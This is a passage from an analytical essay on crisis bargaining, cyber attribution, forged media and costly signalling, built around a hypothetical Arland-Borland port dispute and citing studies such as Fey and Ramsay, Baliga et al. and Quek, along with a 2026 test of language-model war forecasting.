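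The difference is important in Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. They wanted results that would hold for any bargaining procedure, including repeated offers, mediation and arbitration, as long as either state can always choose war instead. They used the *revelation principle*, which is that whatever two states can achieve through a complicated procedure, they can also achieve through a simple one where each reports its type and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind guarantees peace, no other procedure does either.

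Suppose first that everyone knows Arland would win with probability 0.45, but neither state knows how much war would cost the other. An arbitrator can propose giving Arland 0.45 of the port. War costs both states something, so both prefer this split to fighting, and peace is possible however uncertain they are about each other's costs.

Fey and Ramsay prove in general that peace is certain only if a state gets the same deal, on average, however willing it is to fight. If more determined states got better deals, less determined ones would imitate them. A state can therefore get a better deal by being more determined only if there is some risk of war, which gives a determined government a reason to reject the arbitrator's procedure and demand a riskier one.

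Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. In the original port example, a strong Arland won't accept less than 0.5. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a weak Arland just as much, or the weak Arland would pretend to be strong. That leaves at most 0.5 for Borland. If both types are equally likely, Borland expects 0.45 from war, so it would agree. A procedure could therefore always keep the peace in the 50% case. Borland gambled and caused war half the time when it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so its power to set the terms contributed to that war along with the uncertainty.

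If war cost each state only 0.05, a strong Arland would want at least 0.55 of the port and Borland at least 0.5. These shares add up to 1.05, more than the whole port, so no procedure could guarantee peace. An outside power could make that guarantee possible again by adding money worth 0.05 of the port.

Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s, Britain knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

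Gibilisco and colleagues found a similar divide. In their model, more uncertainty can lead to more peace, but only if the uncertainty is large, enough of it is about a state's own costs, and learning costs are moderate. If the uncertainty is only about relative strength, more of it never reduces the risk of war.

This suggests that an AI tool that estimates how battles would go addresses a more persistent problem than one that judges a rival's resolve from opinion polls and speeches. AI weapons may also make battles harder to predict, because satellites can count a rival's tanks but can't show how well its targeting software works.

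### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually start when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon shows how this could happen using an example in which two states must either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both think their chances are even, each expects $30 from war, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is sure of victory, each wants at least $80, so no split can satisfy both.

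In the port dispute, the bargaining range disappears when the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120%. Suppose one side is certain to win, but nobody knows which, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Each state has its own AI forecaster, which is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the other.

| What the two systems forecast | How often |
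|---|---|
| Both name the true winner | 64% |
| Each forecasts victory for its owner | 16% |
| Each forecasts defeat for its owner | 16% |
| Both name the true loser | 4% |

In one crisis out of six, both governments receive a forecast that they will win. Each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each demands at least 70% of the port. This happens even though both systems are working properly and are as accurate as their suppliers said.

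If the two governments compared forecasts and trusted what they saw, the evidence would cancel out. Both would return to a 50% chance of victory and accept any division from 0.4 to 0.6. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi for the principle that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Robert Aumann showed that such people can't "agree to disagree", because once they openly know each other's estimates, they have to revise their own.

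A rival's behaviour can also reveal its forecast. If Arland is ready to fight, it has probably received good news about its chances, which is bad news for Borland. Fey and Ramsay found that mutual optimism never leads to war if both states must agree to fight and both reason correctly. But if either state can start a war alone, as in the port example, private information can still lead to war.

Two conflicting forecasts are therefore dangerous mainly when governments can't or won't learn from the disagreement. Borland can't simply believe a forecast that Arland shows it, because Arland could have invented it. Automation bias would add to the danger if Borland's leaders treated "80%" as a fact and ignored what Arland's confidence implied.

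The example assumes independent errors, which may also make real systems look more accurate than they are. Each state's software would have good records of its own secret weapons and few of its rival's. If both systems treated whatever was missing from their databases as nonexistent, each one's forecasts would be biased towards its own side. Both would then forecast victory much more often than 16% of the time.

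### How well language models forecast crises

Testing whether a language model can forecast a crisis is hard because the model may have read about the outcome during training. Telling it to pretend not to know the outcome doesn't reliably solve this. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoided the problem by testing five models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after all five had finished training.

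The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. At each, they gave the models news articles published up to then and asked for the probability of particular events, such as Iranian attacks on Gulf states or British entry into the war. There were 42 such questions. Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between its forecast and what happened, so perfect forecasts would score 1, and answering 50% every time would score 0.5.

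| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy and shipping | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war and first retaliation | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war and crossing of new thresholds | 0.67 |
| Leadership change and signs of peace | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

The models did better than an uninformed guesser, and did best where events followed from physical and economic constraints. They did worst on the politics of escalation, which matters most in crisis bargaining. Their lowest average score, 0.55, was on questions about whether the war would spread further once nine countries were involved. One model scored only 0.35 on those questions.

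The forecasts from 27 February show why bargaining is hard to predict. All of them treated the American build-up as a serious risk of war. But mediators had also reported progress in talks, and the forecasts differed on what that meant. GPT-5.4's forecast leaned towards treating the build-up as leverage for a deal, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's described it as having created its own momentum towards war. The strikes began the next day. Borland's analysts faced the same problem of interpretation when Arland's troops moved in April.

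Li and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a benchmark, and one good reason to heed the warning is that the scoring method rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that assigns it 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one that assigns it 100% scores 0.70. The questions also come from a single war, and some answers could have changed with a later cut-off date.

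Older tests are less favourable to language models. In ForecastBench, a 2024 test cited by Li and colleagues, models did much worse than expert human forecasters. A 2025 study they also cite found that models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. Both used earlier models, so they may understate what current ones can do. But the 2026 study gives no human scores on the same questions, so it doesn't show that current models forecast as well as experts.

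None of these results supplies the numbers that Borland needs. The questions in the 2026 study were about what would happen next. A bargaining government has to know its chance of winning a war that may never happen and the smallest offer its rival would accept. Events rarely reveal either, so a forecaster has few chances to learn from its mistakes.

### Whether forecasts could replace fighting

If war is partly a destructive way to find out which side is stronger, a forecast that both sides believed could make it unnecessary. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a post from a summer research project at Stanford, describes this possibility and cites some evidence for it. States with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many deaths, perhaps because satellites make it harder to hide forces or launch a surprise attack. This correlation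 may have other causes, though, because states that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) explores a more radical idea, in which each country would send a general to inspect the other's bases and the two sides would then negotiate the result of the war instead of fighting it. No country would normally allow this, because the visitor could take its secrets home and use them to win, so the paper describes a hypothetical pill that would let the inspectors forget what they had seen.

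An AI inspector might come closer to this than a human one. Two states could feed their secret data to a program on a sealed computer, receive only a proposed settlement, and then erase everything else. This is speculation, and the settlement itself would reveal some information. If the program proposed giving Arland half of the port, Borland would learn that Arland was probably strong.

The program would also have to check the data. Fey and Ramsay's results cover every kind of arbitrator. Where they rule out a guarantee of peace, an AI arbitrator that relied on what states chose to tell it could not provide one either. A weak Arland would enter the same records as a strong one. To do better, the program would need evidence that Arland could not fake, such as readings from sensors that Borland also trusted.

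The Stanford post concludes that the hopeful argument is doubtful for a related reason. States want good deals as well as peace, and an opponent that can predict them accurately can offer them less. In the port example, a weak Arland gets 0.5 from a cautious Borland and 0.2 from one that knows Arland is weak, so staying unpredictable is worth up to 0.3 to Arland. The post cites a 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states start with no secrets but deliberately create uncertainty about how heavily they have armed.

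The post suggests that AI prediction would make war less likely between a great power and a small one, because only the great power would benefit from it. Between two great powers, the post suggests, it would change little. The port example casts doubt on the first claim. Only Borland had the AI in that example, and the risk of war rose from zero to 14% when Borland had previously been cautious.

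Another objection, from a reader's comment on the post, is that some leaders gain from a war even if their country loses it, for instance because it rallies the public behind them. An accurate forecast of defeat might not stop such a leader.

Hiding also affects how a ministry should read a system's test results. Suppose Borland's AI reaches 80% accuracy in peacetime by tracking fuel deliveries to Arland's bases. Once Arland suspects this, it can send empty tankers or move fuel at night. Accuracy could then fall towards 65%, where the risk of war in the 70% case is almost 25%. Borland would still be making offers as if accuracy were 80%.

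## Modelling deterrence when the attacker is unknown

Until now, Borland has always known which state it was facing. Suppose that malicious software shuts down the cranes at the river port for a week and nobody admits to it. Arland wants the port, and a third state, Corland, owns a competing port and profits from the closure. Borland has promised to retaliate against any such attack, but first it must decide which state carried it out, a problem called *attribution*.

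Retaliation deters an attacker only if it reaches that attacker. Suppose the attack is worth 0.5 to the state behind it, and retaliation would reduce that state's payoff by 1. If Borland punishes the culprit 80% of the time, the culprit loses 0.3 on average and would do better not to attack. If Borland punishes it only 40% of the time, the culprit gains 0.1 on average.

Retaliating against a state that hasn't attacked also weakens deterrence. Suppose Borland's sensors sometimes give false alarms, so that Corland has a 10% chance of suffering retaliation even when nobody attacks. Attacking then raises that chance to 80%, so only the 70-point increase deters Corland.

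### A defender who has to guess

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this problem with several possible attackers and one defender:

1. At most one state gets an opportunity to attack, for instance because it finds a weakness in the defender's network. It attacks or holds back.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the event, such as the target, the location of the servers and the style of the code.
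3. The defender retaliates against one or more suspects, or against nobody.

The defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong state, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. Iran missed an attack by the Stuxnet worm, and blamed the damage to its centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, intruders were taking data from American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

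In the model, retaliating against the guilty state brings the defender some benefit, perhaps by disrupting the attack or protecting its reputation. Hitting an innocent state subtracts 1 from that benefit. If the benefit is 0.3, retaliation is worth 0.3 against a guilty state and −0.7 against an innocent one, so the defender retaliates only if it is at least 70% sure that the state is guilty.

Suppose Arland and Corland are equally likely to have attacked the port. Borland is only 50% sure of each, below the 70% it needs to retaliate, so it does nothing and both can attack freely. Borland then buys an AI tool that compares the malicious code with past attacks and identifies the right state 80% of the time. Since 80% is above the threshold, Borland now retaliates against whichever state the tool identifies. Its threat is now credible, and an attack worth less than 0.8 to the attacker is no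 longer worthwhile.

One time in five, though, Borland hits the innocent state. The model ends there, so it leaves out how that state responds to what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

### How one aggressive state shelters another

Suppose that Arland and Corland each used to attack ten times a year, and Arland now attacks thirty times. Corland and the tool have not changed, but the same verdict from the tool now implies different probabilities that each state was the attacker.

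| Attacks per year | Chance that Arland is guilty if the tool names it | Chance that Corland is guilty if the tool names it | Corland's risk of retaliation after attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland 10, Corland 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Arland 30, Corland 10 | 92% | 57% | 0% |
| Arland 30, Corland 17 | 88% | 69% | 0% |
| Arland 30, Corland 18 | 87% | 71% | 80% |

In the second row, the tool correctly attributes eight of Corland's ten attacks to Corland, but it also attributes six of Arland's thirty to Corland. Only eight of the fourteen attacks attributed to Corland (57%) are its own, so Borland no longer retaliates when the tool names Corland. Corland can increase its attacks to 17 a year before Borland is sure enough to retaliate again.

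Baliga and colleagues prove the general result that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before, even if they have no dealings with one another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that the defender has a limited amount of suspicion to divide among possible attackers, so when it suspects an aggressive state more, it suspects the others less.

The process doesn't grow without limit, because suspicion depends on each state's share of the attacks. If every state doubled its attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face just as much retaliation. The model therefore has only one equilibrium.

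One practical lesson is that a defender shouldn't concentrate on its worst enemies. Baliga and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing on Russia and China. Wolitzky told MIT News that a defender whose first instinct after every cyberattack is to retaliate against those two would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided the newly detected ones are as easy to trace as the rest.

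Missing an attack can even help the defender if it would otherwise have blamed the wrong state. Suppose the tool had missed the six attacks by Arland that it attributed to Corland. Borland wasn't punishing Arland for those six anyway, so Arland would be no bolder. But every attack the tool attributed to Corland would now be Corland's, and Corland would face retaliation again. A tool that can return "unknown" would have much the same benefit, so a ministry should be wary of one that always attributes an attack to some state.

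Other improvements can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
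| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 33% | 0% |
| Chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's response to an attack it detects | Retaliates | Does nothing |
| Chance that Israel attacks, given an opportunity | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia attacks, given an opportunity | 50% | 100% |

Iran can no longer trust the signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops acting on them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which also makes attacks that look Israeli harder to attribute. Iran sees more attacks than before and punishes none of them.

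Near-certain proof of who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States discovers a fragment of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an attack comes from North Korean servers without the fragment, American analysts have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so the United States hesitates to retaliate. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%. AI that finds such fragments could therefore weaken deterrence even if it never made a mistake.

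These results assume that attackers have some idea of how good the defender's evidence is. If Borland improves its tool in secret, it can only gain, because its rivals don't adjust. But for the same reason, the improvement won't deter them.

Gaining a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. If Borland can reply with a small cyberattack, it may do so when it is unsure who attacked, where it would once have used something stronger, so attackers have less to fear. Adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits some objections, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

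The model also covers a defender that can bind itself in advance, by publishing a doctrine or, more riskily, by automating its retaliation. Such a defender should generally threaten more retaliation than it would choose after the fact, because this makes every attacker more cautious. But once attacks are rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, so the best doctrine may promise less retaliation after such signals. The defender should aim its extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive.

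### Planted evidence

Suppose the attackers now try to fool the tool by planting the other state's marks, such as its code or server addresses, in half of all attacks. The tool is still right 80% of the time in the unaltered half, but only 20% of the time in the half with planted marks. Its overall accuracy drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

Deterrence fails well before that point. If attackers plant marks in more than one attack in six, the tool's accuracy falls below 70% and Borland stops retaliating. Until then, each attacker has a strong reason to plant marks, because doing so cuts its own risk of retaliation from 80% to 20%. So if planting marks is easy, the tool will probably stop deterring attacks soon after attackers learn how it works.

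The tool is useless to Borland if it knows about the planting. But if Borland still believes the supplier's figure of 80%, it will go on retaliating and hit the innocent state half the time, which leaves it worse off than if it had no tool.

States imitate one another. According to American authorities cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools. In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers prefer to imitate a state that is aggressive and easy to detect, identify and copy, because evidence against such a state is the most convincing.

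The imitated state can also benefit. In 2009, researchers traced a worldwide computer intrusion called GhostNet to China, but could not rule out that another state had operated from there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues think such doubts help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that appear to be Chinese.

### Forged recordings and real ones

Bayes' rule applies to a forged recording just as it does to planted code. Suppose Borland thinks there is a 10% chance that Arland has ordered an attack, and then a recording of an Arland general giving the order appears online. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of such a recording leaking if the order is real, and a 1% chance of someone faking one if there is no order. The recording then raises Borland's estimate to about 85%.

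Now suppose that AI makes convincing fakes so easy to make that one appears 25% of the time when there is no order. The same recording then raises the estimate to only 18%. In the security dilemma, Borland attacks only when the estimate is above 20%, so it would not attack.

When forgery is easy, a fake can therefore push Borland into war while it still assumes that fakes are rare. Once it learns that they are common, it may ignore a genuine warning.

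People already disbelieve real evidence in this way. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of small, freshly dug graves that Iran's foreign minister posted after the American strike on the school in Minab. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic.

They also report that during the June 2025 war, many Iranians distrusted Israeli warnings to leave areas that were about to be bombed. The warnings were often vague or inaccurate, and fake alerts circulated alongside official ones. Those cases concern civilians and social media users, who are much less able than a government to check what they are told. But a government could also doubt a true warning from another state in a crisis.

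### Catalytic war

Besides escaping blame, Corland may want Arland and Borland to fight, because a war would weaken both and send their trade to Corland's port. A *catalytic war* is one that a third party provokes between two others.

During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. That never happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that new technology makes something like it more plausible. He opens with an example from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the incident did not escalate further.

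Johnson's argument suggests several ways a third party could use AI. Synthetic video could show one government threatening or attacking another. False data could mislead the analysts or software that interpret a rival's behaviour. The most direct method would be to interfere with the satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack. Johnson thinks this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make it easier. He also worries that leaders flooded with information will rely on quick, intuitive judgements.

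The security dilemma's 20% limit shows when such a provocation is likely to work. If Borland puts the chance that Arland is hostile at 10%, a forgery will push that estimate over the limit if Borland thinks the evidence is more than 2.25 times as likely to appear when Arland is hostile as when it is not. If Borland starts at 1%, the evidence has to seem about 25 times as likely. A forger could therefore succeed with a mediocre fake if the two states are already enemies, but might fail even with a good one if they trust each other.

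A state that only wants to avoid punishment benefits if Borland stops trusting its attribution tool, but a provocateur needs Borland to keep trusting it. The provocateur therefore has a reason to plant evidence rarely and save it for a crisis. This means a tool with an excellent record could be the most useful one for a provocateur to exploit.

Johnson shows how a catalytic war could happen but gives little basis for estimating how likely it is. The provocateur would take a large risk, because Arland and Borland would both have reason to punish it if they discovered what it had done.

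### Synthetic media in the wars of 2025 and 2026

On 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, a video spread in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. It was a *deepfake*, a recording that uses AI to imitate a real person. According to the fact-checking site Alt News, the footage came from a press conference in December 2024, and the voice was most likely AI-generated.

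Several Indian news organisations, including the *Times of India*, reported the admission as real, then deleted or rewrote their stories. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) cites an X account that was already warning on 8 May that the video appeared to be altered with AI. An Indian fact-checker debunked it early the next afternoon in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025). The video briefly changed some headlines, but these reports contain no evidence that it changed either government's decisions.

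The second case is from the war between Israel and Iran a month later. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes how an account on X posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance at 12:05 local time, while the strikes were reportedly still going on. International news outlets republished it as real. About half an hour later, related accounts began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

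The appeal drew no crowd. One post reached 46,000 views, but the others attracted almost no attention. BBC Persian later identified the video as fabricated, and four days after the strike DW's *Fact check* (2025) called it a likely AI fake.

It took much longer to work out who was responsible. In October, nearly four months after the attack, Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely behind the network of more than 50 accounts. The timing was an important clue because it suggested that the operators knew about the strikes in advance. But the conclusion is still a judgement about which explanation fits best, and a government deciding whether to retaliate may not have four months to reach such a judgement.

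Forgeries continued in 2026. On 8 October an attack destroyed a Saudi airliner at Riyadh airport, and a fake video of the missile hitting it soon appeared. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) exposed it the next day. Like the Evin video, it depicted an attack that had really happened, so confirming the attack would not have revealed that the video was fake.

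Exposing a fake doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. In September, people shared a video of a burning American aircraft carrier as news of a fresh Iranian strike, although it had been online since at least March, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, reports that Russian sources have also used AI-generated videos to falsely claim that Russia had captured parts of Ukraine. Such a claim could affect bargaining if it led outsiders to misjudge who was winning.

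### Whether forgeries decide anything

Sceptics can reply that a forgery should rarely decide what a government does, because governments rely on satellites, spies, intercepted messages and private lines to their rivals, not on viral videos. The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this view, since none shows a government using force because of a fake. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also expects deepfake tactics to fail often, though it thinks security services will use them anyway.

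A second source would help Borland in the attribution example. Suppose it has a human spy who, like the AI tool, names the right state 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the tool's. Borland retaliates only when the two agree, because when they disagree, each of the two suspects is equally likely to be guilty. Without planted evidence, Borland punishes the guilty state after 64% of attacks and an innocent one after 4%. If attackers plant marks in half of their attacks and Borland doesn't notice, those figures become 40% and 10%. The spy prevents most of the mistakes the tool would have caused alone, but the planting still weakens deterrence and more than doubles wrongful strikes.

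This protection disappears if the sources share an error. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot's mistake, but a forger who got false data into government databases might have had the same effect.

Private channels expose some forgeries better than others. If a video shows Arland's president declaring war, a call to the president may settle the matter, because an Arland that had really declared war would have little reason to deny it. But if Borland asks whether Arland attacked the port, Arland will say no whether or not it is guilty, so the denial does not change Borland's estimate of the probability that Arland was responsible. Hotlines are therefore least useful for attribution, where a provocateur would most want to cause confusion.

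Leaders also don't always check the facts before they speak. Pakistan's defence minister publicly threatened Israel because of one false article. More recently, *From India to Israel to US*, by Stephen N R, reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited a fake Iranian quotation about nuclear weapons, which had spread from India. Neither case led to fighting, but a public threat can be hard to withdraw.

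The record may also make forgeries look less effective than they are. Fact-checkers can examine a video on X, but not a forged document in a secret file. A government that acted on such a document might never discover the forgery, and if it did, it would have good reason to keep quiet.

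## Choosing signals that stay credible

A government has more reason to bluff when a false signal would do it little harm. To convince a rival, a government therefore needs to take an action that would be too damaging for a government that was bluffing. For example, if Borland wants Arland to believe that it would fight for the port, Borland needs to do something that would harm it too much if it were unwilling to fight.

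Fearon (1997) described two ways to make such a signal costly. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

- *Tying hands*: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. Borland's president vows on television to defend the port, and voters and allies will punish her if she gives it up. Scholars call this punishment *audience costs*.
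- *Sunk costs*: the sender pays now, whatever happens. Borland spends money on a show of force that it can't recover.
- *Instalment costs*: the sender pays later, whatever happens. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.
- *Reducible costs*: the sender pays now, but recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word. Borland builds bomb shelters, which will save lives if it fights and are wasted if it doesn't.

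Suppose the port is worth 8 to a determined Borland, which would fight if challenged, and 3 to a bluffing Borland, which would give the port up. If Arland believes the signal, it drops its claim 60% of the time and challenges Borland the other 40%. For simplicity, fighting, giving up the port and sending no signal are all worth 0 to Borland.

| Signal | When Borland pays | Determined Borland's average gain | Bluffer's average gain |
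|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, penalty of 6 | Later, if it backs down | 4.8 | −0.6 |
| Sunk cost of 3 | Now | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Instalment cost of 3 | Later | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Reducible cost of 3 | Now, but recovers it by fighting | 3.0 | −1.2 |

All four signals are worth sending if Borland is determined, but not if it is bluffing. Tying hands is the best option for an honest sender, which never incurs the penalty. But a leader who has made a public vow finds it harder to back down, and Fearon's model suggests that tying hands therefore carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

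The sunk cost separates a determined Borland from a bluffing one only because the port is worth more to the determined one. If the port were worth 8 to the bluffer too, both would expect to gain 4.8 from being believed, and any sunk cost would deter both or neither. A reducible cost of 6 would still separate them, because only the determined Borland expects to recover any of it.

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's naval blockade carried an instalment cost, because it committed the United States to what he warned could be months of sacrifice. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, which was a reducible cost. Soviet intelligence then reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just before he proposed a settlement. He also received reports of a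 higher American nuclear alert and an imminent intervention in Cuba, so nobody can tell how much the hospital report influenced his decision.

### What Quek's experiments found

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and randomly assigned each to an experiment on one kind of signal. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They were also told that the signal's cost was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

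| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When signalling costs were low, only reducible costs made a threat more believable than no cost at all. The other kinds' lack of effect at this level fits Fearon's argument that a half-hearted signal can reveal weakness, since a determined state would have sent a stronger one. High sunk costs and firmly tied hands clearly made threats more believable. For instalment costs, the difference between 0 and 10 was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future costs.

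The table does not reliably show which kind of signal is most credible overall, though comparisons within a row are safer. A cost of zero means the same thing in every row, but its average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone apparently changed the ratings by more than a point.

Participants also knew the exact cost, which a government would have to estimate, and they had nothing at stake. In Quek's earlier games with real incentives, people were no more likely to give way after a sunk-cost signal than without one.

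### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Borland's signals were about *resolve*, its willingness to fight. When Arland sent its bridging units home in April, it was signalling *restraint*, meaning that it did not intend to attack. States often need to show both. As Schelling noted, "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes this reassurance among the requirements for an effective threat.

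Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that restraint is generally harder to signal than willingness to fight. One reason is that a state that is growing stronger has an incentive to behave well until it is strong enough not to, whatever its aims. American observers learned little from China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, because a hostile China would also have wanted to avoid opposition while it grew. Growing power makes a threat more credible, because a rising state that is ready to fight today will probably be readier later.

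Honest senders also tend to lose more by signalling restraint than by signalling resolve. A determined Borland loses nothing by vowing to defend the port if it keeps the vow. But if a peaceful Arland cuts its army to reassure Borland, it becomes more vulnerable to Corland. Peaceful states therefore prefer small gestures, which aggressive states can easily copy.

Finally, the rival may not know which aim explains a state's behaviour. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. A state that wants to seem harmless will name the least threatening motive, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. But in bargaining, states gain by being honest about their priorities. In the 1960s the United States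 acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Yoder allows that reassurance may still be possible. A declining state could, for example, pull back from a region and watch how its rising rival behaves there with fewer constraints. That behaviour would be better evidence of the rival's intentions than good behaviour under pressure, but the declining state may lose the region.

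### When software reads the signals

These arguments assume that a person receives the signal. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, so software will probably process more signals before a person sees them, or select which ones a person sees.

Machines could misread signals meant for people. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems and concluded in a 2020 report that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND presented this as an implication of the game, not as something that happened in it. Just Security quotes a related warning, also an argument rather than a test result, from the signalling scholar Keren Yarhi-Milo. She says that simplified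 models can direct attention to indicators that make sense within a dataset but mislead in the real world.

The April crisis illustrates how a missed gesture could lead to war. Seeing the bridging units go home cut Borland's estimate of an invasion from 25% to 5%, because only one of the nine possible invaders would have sent them home. If Borland's software misses the withdrawal and its leaders think it would have noticed one, they conclude that Arland must be among the 16 that kept their equipment at the river. Eight of those are invaders, so the estimate rises to 50%. If the leaders know that the software misses 40% of withdrawals, the estimate still rises to 35%. Both figures are above the 20% limit for peace in the security dilemma, so Borland attacks even though Arland tried to reassure it.

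There is better evidence that AI can find things people try to hide, since Maven already detects and tracks objects for American forces. This could make some signals of restraint more credible. If Borland could be sure of spotting spare bridging equipment in a forest, an invader could no longer fool Borland by sending its main equipment home. But hidden forces also help keep the peace. RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance relies on conditions that may not hold as machines take over tasks that once required people. If one of those conditions is that mobile missiles are hard to find, better detection would increase the advantage of striking first.

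AI could also make some displays easier to fake. In the port example, the bluffer expected to gain 1.8 from being believed, so a sunk cost of 3 deterred it. If decoys and computer-generated radio traffic could imitate the same show of force at a cost of 1, bluffing would be worthwhile. The forged videos of recent wars make this plausible, but the idea that such a display would fool a government with satellites and spies is still conjecture.

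CSIS expects states to try harder to learn how their rivals use AI. A state would need this knowledge to choose a signal that its rival's software will detect. Borland could publish how its software identifies a withdrawal so that a peaceful Arland would know how to reassure it, but an Arland planning to invade could use the same information to deceive it.

### Signals about AI itself

Signals can also be about AI itself. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applies Quek's scheme to AI policy.

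| Kind of cost | CSET's examples |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | Licensing requirements for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible | Investments in AI models that are easier to interpret, work on shared standards |

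Some of these signals would do little to distinguish peaceful states from aggressive ones, because an army planning an invasion also wants weapons that work and would gladly pay for testing facilities and interpretable models. Accounting for chips is more promising, because it could expose a project that an aggressive state posing as peaceful would want to hide.

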